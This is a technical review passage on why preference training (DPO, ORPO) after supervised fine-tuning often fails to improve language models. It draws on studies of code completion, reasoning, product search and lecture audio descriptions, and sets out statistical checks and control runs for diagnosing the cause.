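In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) in effect asked whether rejected outputs teach a model anything that chosen ones do not. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models to fill gaps in code without inventing functions, variables or other names. The chosen output was the developer's own code. The rejected output came from a stronger model instructed to introduce a plausible mistake.

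SFT used only the chosen outputs from about 100,000 pairs, while DPO and ORPO used both outputs in each pair. ORPO combines the SFT loss with a term that compares the two outputs, and needs no frozen model. The main measure was how often a model reproduced the developer's code exactly on 1,950 held-out examples.

| Model | Before training | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.9% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 13.3% |
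| 7 billion parameters | 42.9% | 61.7% | 62.4% | 24.2% |

SFT beat DPO by a wide margin and came within a point of ORPO. On eight other tests of the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT and ORPO stayed within two points of each other. The rejected outputs therefore added little once the model was trained to imitate the developer's code. More data did not improve SFT beyond 50,000 examples, which gave the same 61.7% as the full set.

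Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's collapse to outputs that continue past the end of the gap, but their own check suggests that this is only part of the cause. When they cut each output to the correct number of lines, the larger DPO model's exact-match score rose only from 24.2% to 25.8%. Likelihood displacement is another possible cause, because the chosen and rejected texts often differ in a single name, but the study does not report the probabilities needed to confirm it. The experiment compares the methods as alternatives, so it does not test what DPO would add after SFT on the same code.

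### Gains after imitation has stopped helping

*Olmo 3* compares further SFT with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already been through extensive SFT. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, lowered the average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same starting model raised the average to 72.9, with the Qwen3 32B answers as chosen outputs and answers from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B as rejected ones.

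The gains were largest in mathematics and programming. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 58.8 to 66.3. The score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The developers suspect that the new answers were worse than the texts the model had already learned to imitate, so only the contrast between them and even worse answers was still useful.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the difference in quality between the two texts in a preference pair can improve a model even if neither text is better than what the model already writes. In the paper's simplest demonstration, quality meant the number of sections with bold headings, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 such sections per answer before training.

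| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with three sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, three sections preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two sections preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three sections | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards three sections. DPO pushed it towards more, and it went far beyond anything in the data, producing 81 headings by making nearly every word a heading. Estimates of headroom based on samples may therefore be unreliable, since DPO can move a model outside the range of its own outputs. DPO can also make those outputs worse, as it did here.

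In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues paired the greedy outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. SFT on the 8B model's own outputs lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 62.7. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3 when the 8B model's outputs were preferred, even though they were no better than what it would already have written. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 63.2. The gain was only 0.4 points, but the reversed pairs show that it depended on which model's outputs were preferred.

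The source of the rejected outputs explains much of the difference from Pan and colleagues' result. When the current model generates the rejected outputs, the updates that make them less likely cancel on average, so the model only learns to imitate the preferred outputs. When a weaker model generates them, the updates do not cancel, and training also moves the model away from the errors that the weaker model makes more often. Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. They showed that the difference between a better teacher and a worse one points, on average, towards the correct answer, even if both teachers are worse than the student.

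Ranking a model's own samples by similarity also provides a contrast, but probably a less consistent one. In the heading experiment, every pair differs in the same way, so thousands of small updates add up. A weaker reasoning model also makes similar mistakes across many problems. With similarity rankings, a sample may score higher because of its length on one input, a fact on the next and a chance choice of synonym on a third. The chance differences mostly cancel across inputs, and the model learns something general from the rest only if it has recurring faults after SFT.

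Olmo 3's benchmarks also differ in that they mostly test whether an answer is correct, and a model that already imitates its training texts well can still get much better at answering correctly. A test based on similarity to one reference answer leaves less room for improvement, because part of the remaining difference comes from the writer's unpredictable choice of words.

Gains also depended on how much the chosen and rejected answers differed in quality. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on 21 datasets, each with answers from two Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Gains grew with the average rating gap up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Two datasets made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse. Their chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and their rejected answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. The probabilities of both chosen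 and rejected answers fell during this training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good answers.

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model but reached a different conclusion about the chosen answers. Improving those answers while keeping the gap about the same raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the chosen answers unchanged raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4. Geng and colleagues found little benefit from improving the chosen answers further once they were as good as the model's own. The findings about the gap could be consistent if Pan and colleagues' pairs were already past the plateau, but the disagreement about the chosen answers remains.

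DPO can reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to the preference data, even with a dataset that has worked before. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes applying DPO with Olmo 3's pairs to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. At first the result was less accurate than the SFT model. The cause was a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly over the sub-networks, which had settings meant for much higher learning rates. During DPO it changed the main sub-network for 54% of tokens. With the mechanism switched off, the figure was 5%, and DPO improved the quality of answers while preserving reasoning. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that SFT had left nothing to gain.

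### Samples that all score about the same

SFT can also reduce headroom by making a model's samples more alike. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the effect in reinforcement learning. Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a model's outputs receive for one input, or equivalently half the average squared difference between two random outputs. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

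$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the reward variance at the start, averaged over the training inputs. If the standard deviation falls to a tenth, $V$ falls to a hundredth and this lower bound becomes 4.6 times as long. The result holds even for a reward that ranks every pair of outputs correctly. A less accurate reward that separates the outputs more clearly can therefore train a model faster.

Razin and colleagues also proved that the same reward can have high variance for one language model and low variance for another. A similarity score that clearly separated a base model's outputs may hardly separate the same model's outputs after SFT.

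The proofs cover reinforcement learning with policy gradients. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so low variance in the scores does not slow its training. But when the scores vary little, the model learns from differences that are mostly chance or, if a minimum-gap filter is used, loses most of its training pairs.

Low variance in the scores also means that the model must drift further from the frozen model for the same improvement. Under the normal model used earlier, the average score rises by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations at a given KL divergence from the frozen model. With a standard deviation of 0.07, raising the average from 0.60 to 0.65 takes a divergence of about 0.26. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the same gain takes 3.1, twelve times as much. This larger drift makes harm from likelihood displacement and errors in the score more likely.

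### Whether SFT scores predict later gains

The evidence is mixed on whether models with the lowest SFT scores gain most from DPO, as they would if headroom were simply the distance to a perfect score. The table compares models within each study, using scores averaged over several benchmarks for Geng and colleagues and accuracy for Feng and Yang.

| Starting model | Pairs | Score before DPO | Gain |
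|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Yang: GPT-2, full fine-tuning | Correct label over wrong label | 89.87 | +0.18 |
| GPT-2, LoRA | The same | 87.70 | +0.78 |
| Geng and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Answers by weaker models | 63.9 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | The same | 57.8 | +1.2 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.2 | +6.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | The same two models, other prompts | 50.0 | +5.0 |

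The weaker model gained more in the first two comparisons and less in the third. Llama-3.2-3B and Tülu had almost the same initial score, yet Tülu gained five times as much. Their benchmarks and preference pairs differed. Meta had also already trained the Llama model on preferences, which had probably produced some of the possible gain before the experiment began.

A high SFT score predicts a model's final score better than it predicts how much the model will improve. GPT-2 scored higher after DPO when it had first been through nine passes of SFT rather than three. Similarly, in a single-run comparison in *Olmo 3*, the SFT model scored 70.1 and the DPO model 72.7. After both received the same reinforcement learning, the DPO model still led by 74.1 to 71.9.

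The score of a greedy output does not measure the quality of the model's other possible outputs. Two SFT models can both score 0.64 even though one produces nearly identical samples and the other's samples include much better answers. In Zhao and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the checkpoint with the best ROUGE score was not the one that gained most from training on rankings. Scoring eight samples and the minimum Bayes risk output for each checkpoint, on inputs that SFT did not use, would predict the gain from DPO more directly than the greedy score does, and it requires no DPO run.

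## How to tell the causes apart

A model that scores no better after DPO may have learned its preference pairs without changing what it writes, learned from a misleading similarity score, or had little room to improve. The test may also have been too small to detect a change. Chance is the first explanation to rule out, because checking for it requires no further training and the other explanations matter only if the lack of improvement is real.

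### Paired intervals

Suppose a researcher tests an SFT model and its DPO successor on the same 500 inputs, with scores from 0 to 100, and subtracts the first model's score from the second's on each input. The changes average −0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 6. The 95% confidence interval for the average change is

$$-0.3 \pm 1.96\times\frac{6}{\sqrt{500}} \;\approx\; -0.8 \text{ to } +0.2$$

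The interval includes zero, so the test has not shown a regression, but a loss of 0.8 points is still plausible, so we can't conclude that the models are equally good. The test would need about 3,100 inputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 0.3 points.

Subtracting the two models' scores on each input narrows the interval, because inputs that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, and subtracting removes that shared variation. If each model's scores vary across inputs with a standard deviation of 15, treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give an interval of ±1.9 points instead of ±0.5. For metrics that are not averages of per-input scores, such as F1 and BLEU, a paired bootstrap can give the interval. A program draws 500 inputs at random with replacement, recomputes both models' scores on that draw, repeats this a few thousand times and takes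 the middle 95% of the differences.

Both methods assume that the inputs are independent, but test inputs often come in groups, such as several questions about one document. If each group has $m$ inputs and the changes within a group have correlation $r$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\,r$$

With 50 documents, ten questions on each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, which widens the interval in the example to between −1.2 and +0.6. Resampling whole documents in the bootstrap has the same effect.

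Several judgements of the same output also form a group. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) had experts write answers consistent with an Islamic ethical framework and paired most of them with model answers the experts had rejected. Two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model went through SFT on the experts' answers and DPO on general preference data, but only one also trained on the 5,386 expert pairs. Three assessors compared the two models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the model with the extra pairs in 28.0% of the 450 judgements and the other in 20.9%.

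If all the judgements were independent, equally good models would produce a lead this large only about 2% of the time. Sencar and colleagues took a majority vote on each prompt, which raised the figure to 17%, so they treat the gain as inconclusive. The vote may have overcorrected for dependence between judgements, because it discarded the quarter of prompts that had no majority, and the assessors agreed barely more often than chance would predict, which suggests their judgements were close to independent. Resampling whole prompts with all three judgements would have kept the discarded information.

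Either way, the extra pairs did much less than SFT on the experts' answers. The model trained on those answers won 51.3% of judgements, against 14.4% for a model trained without them. An expert had written the chosen output in 91% of the pairs, so the model had probably already learned to imitate most of the chosen outputs. That would have limited what the pairs could add.

### Seeds and selected checkpoints

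A confidence interval computed over test inputs applies only to the two models tested. Repeating DPO with another random seed changes the order of the pairs, among other things, and produces a different model. If three runs changed the score by −0.3, +0.2 and −0.5 points, the average would be −0.2, but the 95% interval would extend from −1.1 to +0.7. Three seeds can expose an unstable method, but they are too few to measure a small effect. If the claim is about the whole recipe, SFT should also be repeated with different seeds, as in *AD4EDU*, which trained a separate SFT model for each DPO seed.

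Choosing the best checkpoint adds a bias in DPO's favour. If ten DPO checkpoints were all exactly as good as the SFT model, each measured change on 100 development inputs, with the same standard deviation of 6, would have a standard error of 0.6 points, and the best of ten independent measurements would show a gain of about 0.9 points. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real bias is smaller, but it can easily exceed the effect under study. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of inputs and reporting its score on another removes this bias. The SFT baseline should have as many checkpoints to choose from.

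Scores on small development sets are unreliable even without selection. Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026), in *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, trained a model to detect polarising posts on social media. After SFT and DPO, its F1 score was 0.789 on 160 development posts and 0.766 on 1,452 test posts. With 160 posts, the standard error of accuracy is about three percentage points, so chance alone could explain the drop.

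### A check for each explanation

The most useful extra measurement is the ranking score (the score used to label the training pairs) of the finished model's test outputs. If it has risen, DPO has taught the model what the labels rewarded. Together with preference accuracy on held-out pairs and a few samples from the SFT model, this score is enough to tell most of the explanations apart.

| Explanation | Check | Predicted result | What else could look the same |
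|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Paired interval over test inputs, and several seeds | The interval includes zero and the sign varies between seeds | A real change too small for the test |
| Memorised pairs | Preference accuracy on training and held-out pairs | High on training pairs, near 50% on held-out pairs | Labels that are mostly random |
| Accuracy that does not reach the generated text | Ranking score of new outputs, probability of chosen outputs, and the text itself | Held-out accuracy is high but the ranking score is flat or lower | Little headroom, if the ranking score is flat |
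| Mismatch between ranking score and test | Both scores on the same new outputs | The ranking score rises while the test metric stalls or falls | A test metric that misses real improvements |
| Little headroom | Best-of-$K$ and minimum Bayes risk selection from the SFT model's samples | Both gains are small | A fault common to all the samples |

A flat ranking score with high held-out accuracy is the hardest result to interpret. Counting how many greedy outputs changed during DPO can help. If almost all are identical to the SFT model's, training may have changed the probabilities, but it has rarely changed the tokens that greedy decoding picks. If most outputs have changed but the average score has not, low headroom or uninformative labels are more likely. Reading a few dozen of the changed outputs should reveal repetition, missing endings and other damage that an average can hide.

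Selecting outputs by ranking score, without any training, can help show whether the score or the DPO training is at fault. For each held-out input, a program samples eight outputs from the SFT model, keeps the one with the highest ranking score and measures it with the test metric. If selection does not improve the test metric, the ranking score was a poor guide before DPO began. If selection improves the test metric but DPO lowers it, the training is probably at fault. When the ranking score and the test metric use the same reference answer, they share the lucky matches in wording described earlier, so the check needs a second reference answer or a human judge.

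The causes can also act together. A ranking score that is only weakly related to quality should shrink the gain but not reverse it, as the covariance result showed. If likelihood displacement lowers the test score by more than this small gain, the score falls overall. A researcher who finds either cause may stop looking for the other.

### When more pairs lowered the test score

A later experiment by Gupta and colleagues illustrates the check for mismatch. For each post, the model wrote a short explanation and then a label. To build pairs, they sampled several outputs per post and ranked correct outputs first, those that wrongly flagged a harmless post second, and those that missed a polarising post last, because they considered a miss more harmful than a false alarm. They generated 721 pairs and kept 330 after removing duplicates and pairs of very unequal length.

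The last column below applies their ranking to the test results, with two points for a correct answer, one for a wrongly flagged post and none for a miss.

| Training | F1 | Missed posts | Wrongly flagged posts | Average ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.7795 | 158 | 137 | 1.69 |
| SFT, then DPO on 330 pairs | 0.7889 | 132 | 155 | 1.71 |
| SFT, then DPO on 721 pairs | 0.7637 | 64 | 274 | 1.72 |

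With 721 pairs, F1 fell below its starting point while the ranking points continued to rise. The model missed far fewer harmful posts but flagged twice as many harmless ones. The ranking gives more points for a wrongly flagged post than for a missed one, while F1, averaged over the two classes, does not favour one kind of error in this way. The pattern holds as long as a wrongly flagged post earns more than about 43% of the credit for a correct answer.

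Gupta and colleagues blame noise in the larger set of pairs. Their explanation remains possible because filtering changed both the number and the quality of the pairs. Training on 330 pairs drawn at random from the 721 would separate the effects of number and quality. With the filtered pairs, the model judged eight more posts correctly out of 1,452, but at least 44 verdicts changed, and chance could easily produce a gain of that size. The loss of 43 correct posts with the larger set is harder to explain by chance.

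A second comparison shows that the preference pairs must match the kind of output the model writes. DPO on pairs with written explanations raised F1 from 0.771 to 0.789 for a model whose SFT data included explanations. For a model that had learned to give only the label, the same DPO procedure lowered F1 from 0.781 to 0.699.

### Three control runs

Measurements on a single DPO model can suggest a cause, but testing it usually requires another training run that differs in one respect.

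**Continued SFT on the chosen outputs** is a control that isolates the effect of comparing them with rejected outputs. DPO also gives the model more training and often new text, either of which could raise the score without any preferences. The two runs should use equal compute. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass through a model takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. If a forward pass on one output is one unit, DPO uses eight units per pair, because it runs both outputs forward and backward through the trained model and forward through the frozen one. SFT uses three units on the chosen output alone, so it can make about 2.7 passes over the data for each pass of DPO. SFT also needs its own learning rate, because an unsuitable one could weaken the control.

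**Shuffled labels** isolate the effect of the ranking. The researcher swaps the chosen and rejected outputs in a random half of the pairs and keeps the texts, the loss and the number of steps the same. If true and shuffled labels give the same test score, the ranking had no effect that the test could detect. But random labels push the model in conflicting directions, so it tends to stay closer to the frozen model. Unless the researcher measures how far each model has moved, harm from the ranking can be mistaken for an effect of moving further. Reversing every label, as Geng and colleagues did, gives a stronger contrast for the same amount of training.

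**Training on pairs ranked by the test metric** shows whether the similarity score is mismatched to the test. The samples stay the same, and only the score used to rank them changes. If this run improves the test result and the similarity run does not, the similarity score is the problem. If neither improves it, the cause is more likely to be the training or too little room for improvement. Zhao and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that ranking summaries by ROUGE, their test metric, gave almost the same gain as ranking them by another score. A model trained on the test metric is useful only for diagnosis, because the metric is no longer independent of its training. When people provide the test judgements, a project may be able to afford only a few hundred human-labelled pairs, so the similarity run should use the same number.

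### A study with the control and one without it

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) included a continued-SFT control in *Sequent-Prover*. They trained language models to translate questions into formal logic and check the translations with a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true. SFT used successful attempts by a stronger model, and DPO trained the models to prefer those attempts to failed or poorly supported ones. In the control, a 4-billion-parameter model received more SFT instead of DPO, with the same training compute. Each model made four attempts at 1,000 problems from five benchmarks.

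| Training | Average accuracy | Correct at least once in four attempts | Correct in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |

More SFT, shown in the last row, achieved the same three-point gain in problems solved every time as DPO. Without that row, the gain would look like a benefit of preferences. DPO still led by 1.2 points in average accuracy, but Ganguly and colleagues give no interval for this lead. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across problems, the interval would extend 1.9 points in each direction, which is more than the lead. More SFT also slightly reduced the share of problems solved at least once, which suggests that it made the model's attempts more alike. The experiment shows the value of the control, but its labels depended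 on correct answers and solver checks, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of similarity rankings.

*Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing control. It describes a model that answers a shopper's query by generating short codes that identify products. A language-model judge scored candidate products, and the researchers then trained the model either on the high-scoring products alone, as the control, or with an added DPO loss that compared high and low scorers. They measured judged relevance, which combines another judge's ratings with measures of product quality, and purchase recall, which is the share of the products people bought that appear in the first ten results.

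| Training | Judged relevance | Purchase recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2811 | 0.2840 |
| SFT on products from existing search results | 0.2930 | 0.2767 |
| The same source, SFT with DPO | 0.2937 | Not reported |
| The model's own candidates added, SFT with DPO | 0.2950 | 0.2745 |

The largest gain came from SFT. With the same source of products, DPO added 0.0007, well below the 0.002 that Kangaspunta and colleagues consider meaningful in practice. The score in the last row is another 0.0013 higher, but that run also used different data. They say that attributing the gain to DPO would require an SFT run with the same data and number of steps as the last row. They also list repeated seeds and uncertainty for each query as future work.

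Purchase recall fell while judged relevance rose, which matches the table's prediction for mismatch. The drop appeared after SFT alone, so the DPO loss did not start it. The test may also explain part of the drop, because shoppers cannot buy a product that the search engine never showed them, so a better result that is new to the system earns no credit. Similarity to a single reference answer can likewise underrate a good output that takes a different form. The rise in judged relevance may also be unreliable, because Kangaspunta and colleagues had not yet verified that the training and test judges were independent.

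### A worked case: audio descriptions of lectures

In *AD4EDU*, the task is to describe what appears on a lecture's slides for blind and low-vision students, briefly enough to fit the lecturer's pauses. A language model given the video clip ranked the descriptions in some of the preference pairs. In the other pairs, one description followed a set of accessibility rules and the other broke one of the rules. Neither kind of pair used similarity scores. *AD4EDU* applied DPO to nine SFT models, using about 2,700 pairs. The table shows the results for one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B with text input. The rubric scores come from a single seed and a sample of 150 test moments, and the other results are averages over three seeds and 516 moments.

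| Measure | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.344 | 0.321 |
| BERTScore | 0.526 | 0.473 |
| Compliance with the rules, checked by a program | 0.839 | 0.745 |
| CLIPScore, a match between text and image | 0.656 | 0.683 |
| LLM-AD-Eval, a language-model judge | 0.635 | 0.687 |
| Rubric based on the rules, scored by GPT-5.5 from 1 to 10 | 5.37 | 6.32 |

Overall, DPO did not beat SFT when two other language models directly compared the descriptions from each. The 95% intervals for the SFT model's share of wins, adjusted for the grouping of moments by lecture, were 39% to 71% and 47% to 78%. Both include 50%, so neither comparison established a winner.

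The paper presents the rubric judge as the only signal that ranks the DPO model first. But CLIPScore also rose for all nine models, and LLM-AD-Eval rose for seven. The rise in LLM-AD-Eval is harder to dismiss than the rise in CLIPScore. CLIPScore was higher for the compliant description in only 48.8% of test pairs, and a bare reading of the slide title scored above almost every trained model, so its rise means little.

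Chance is unlikely to explain the lower chrF scores, which fell for all nine models, but it could explain the results of the direct comparisons. Preference accuracy on held-out pairs peaked at step 400 of 686, early in the second pass over the data, then declined while the margin kept growing, which suggests overtraining. The paper suggests that some of this accuracy may have come from pairs whose preferred description had already been an SFT target, in which case DPO was partly repeating what SFT had taught.

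Mismatch between chrF and the rules also played a part. On 250 pairs in which the two descriptions differed by one broken rule, chrF chose the compliant text in 61.2% of cases, compared with 85.4% for the rubric with chrF as a last tie-breaker. Because chrF agrees so weakly with the rules, it is a poor test of whether DPO taught them. But weak agreement should produce a small rise in chrF, and chrF fell for every model. Scores on the programmed check of the rules also fell for all nine models, even though the rules had supplied some of the labels.

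Two explanations remain plausible. The pairs ranked by the video-watching model may have counteracted the rule-based pairs, since they outnumbered them by more than two to one and that model's ranking changed with the order of presentation in 14.7% of cases. Alternatively, DPO may have changed the descriptions in ways that neither kind of pair rewarded. Training on the rule-based pairs alone would test the first explanation. Using the video-watching model to rate the new descriptions would test the second.

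It is also uncertain which test to use. Four blind or low-vision people compared 400 pairs of descriptions, but these were not outputs of the SFT and DPO models. In pairs that differed in length, they mostly preferred the longer description, which the rules penalise, and the rubric matched only 16.5% of their choices. A model could therefore follow the rules more closely and produce descriptions that these listeners like less. However, they heard each description on its own, so a long one never covered the lecturer's voice.

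### Choosing a remedy or stopping at SFT

When the interval includes both zero and a worthwhile gain, the next step is a larger test or more seeds. Changing the loss at that point only creates another model that the test cannot distinguish from the first.

If the model separates held-out pairs but its new text has not improved, the training needs adjusting. When the chosen outputs have become less probable, a lower learning rate, earlier stopping or an added SFT term may help. When they have become much more probable but the model still never generates them, as with Manacá-1B's refusals, those changes don't address the problem, and direct SFT on the desired answers is a better choice. If the model has memorised its training pairs, it needs more inputs and fewer passes over them. Drawing extra pairs from the same inputs helps less, because they repeat the same prompts and reference answers.

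Mismatch requires new labels or a better test. Relabelling is easier because the samples already exist. A researcher can score them against several reference answers, reject any that change a number or drop a negation, or have a stronger judge rank them. To check the test, people can compare the two models' outputs without knowing which model produced which. Two hundred such comparisons, without ties, give a win rate accurate to about seven percentage points, which is enough to reveal a large disagreement with the automatic metric.

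If the gains fail for lack of headroom, changing the loss or learning rate will not recover them. New inputs, better reference answers or samples from a more varied model could create headroom, and the first two are also useful for further SFT.

A team can often decide to stop at SFT before running DPO. The 500-input test in the first example would reliably detect a change of about 0.75 points. If minimum Bayes risk selection from the SFT model gains only 0.3 points and best-of-$K$ selection gains little more on a second reference answer, even a successful DPO run would probably look like a failure on that test. After a DPO run, the SFT model is still the better choice if the gain appears only in the ranking score, disappears with a new seed or is no larger than the gain from continued SFT. In the last case, continued SFT is simpler because it needs no sampling, ranking or frozen model.
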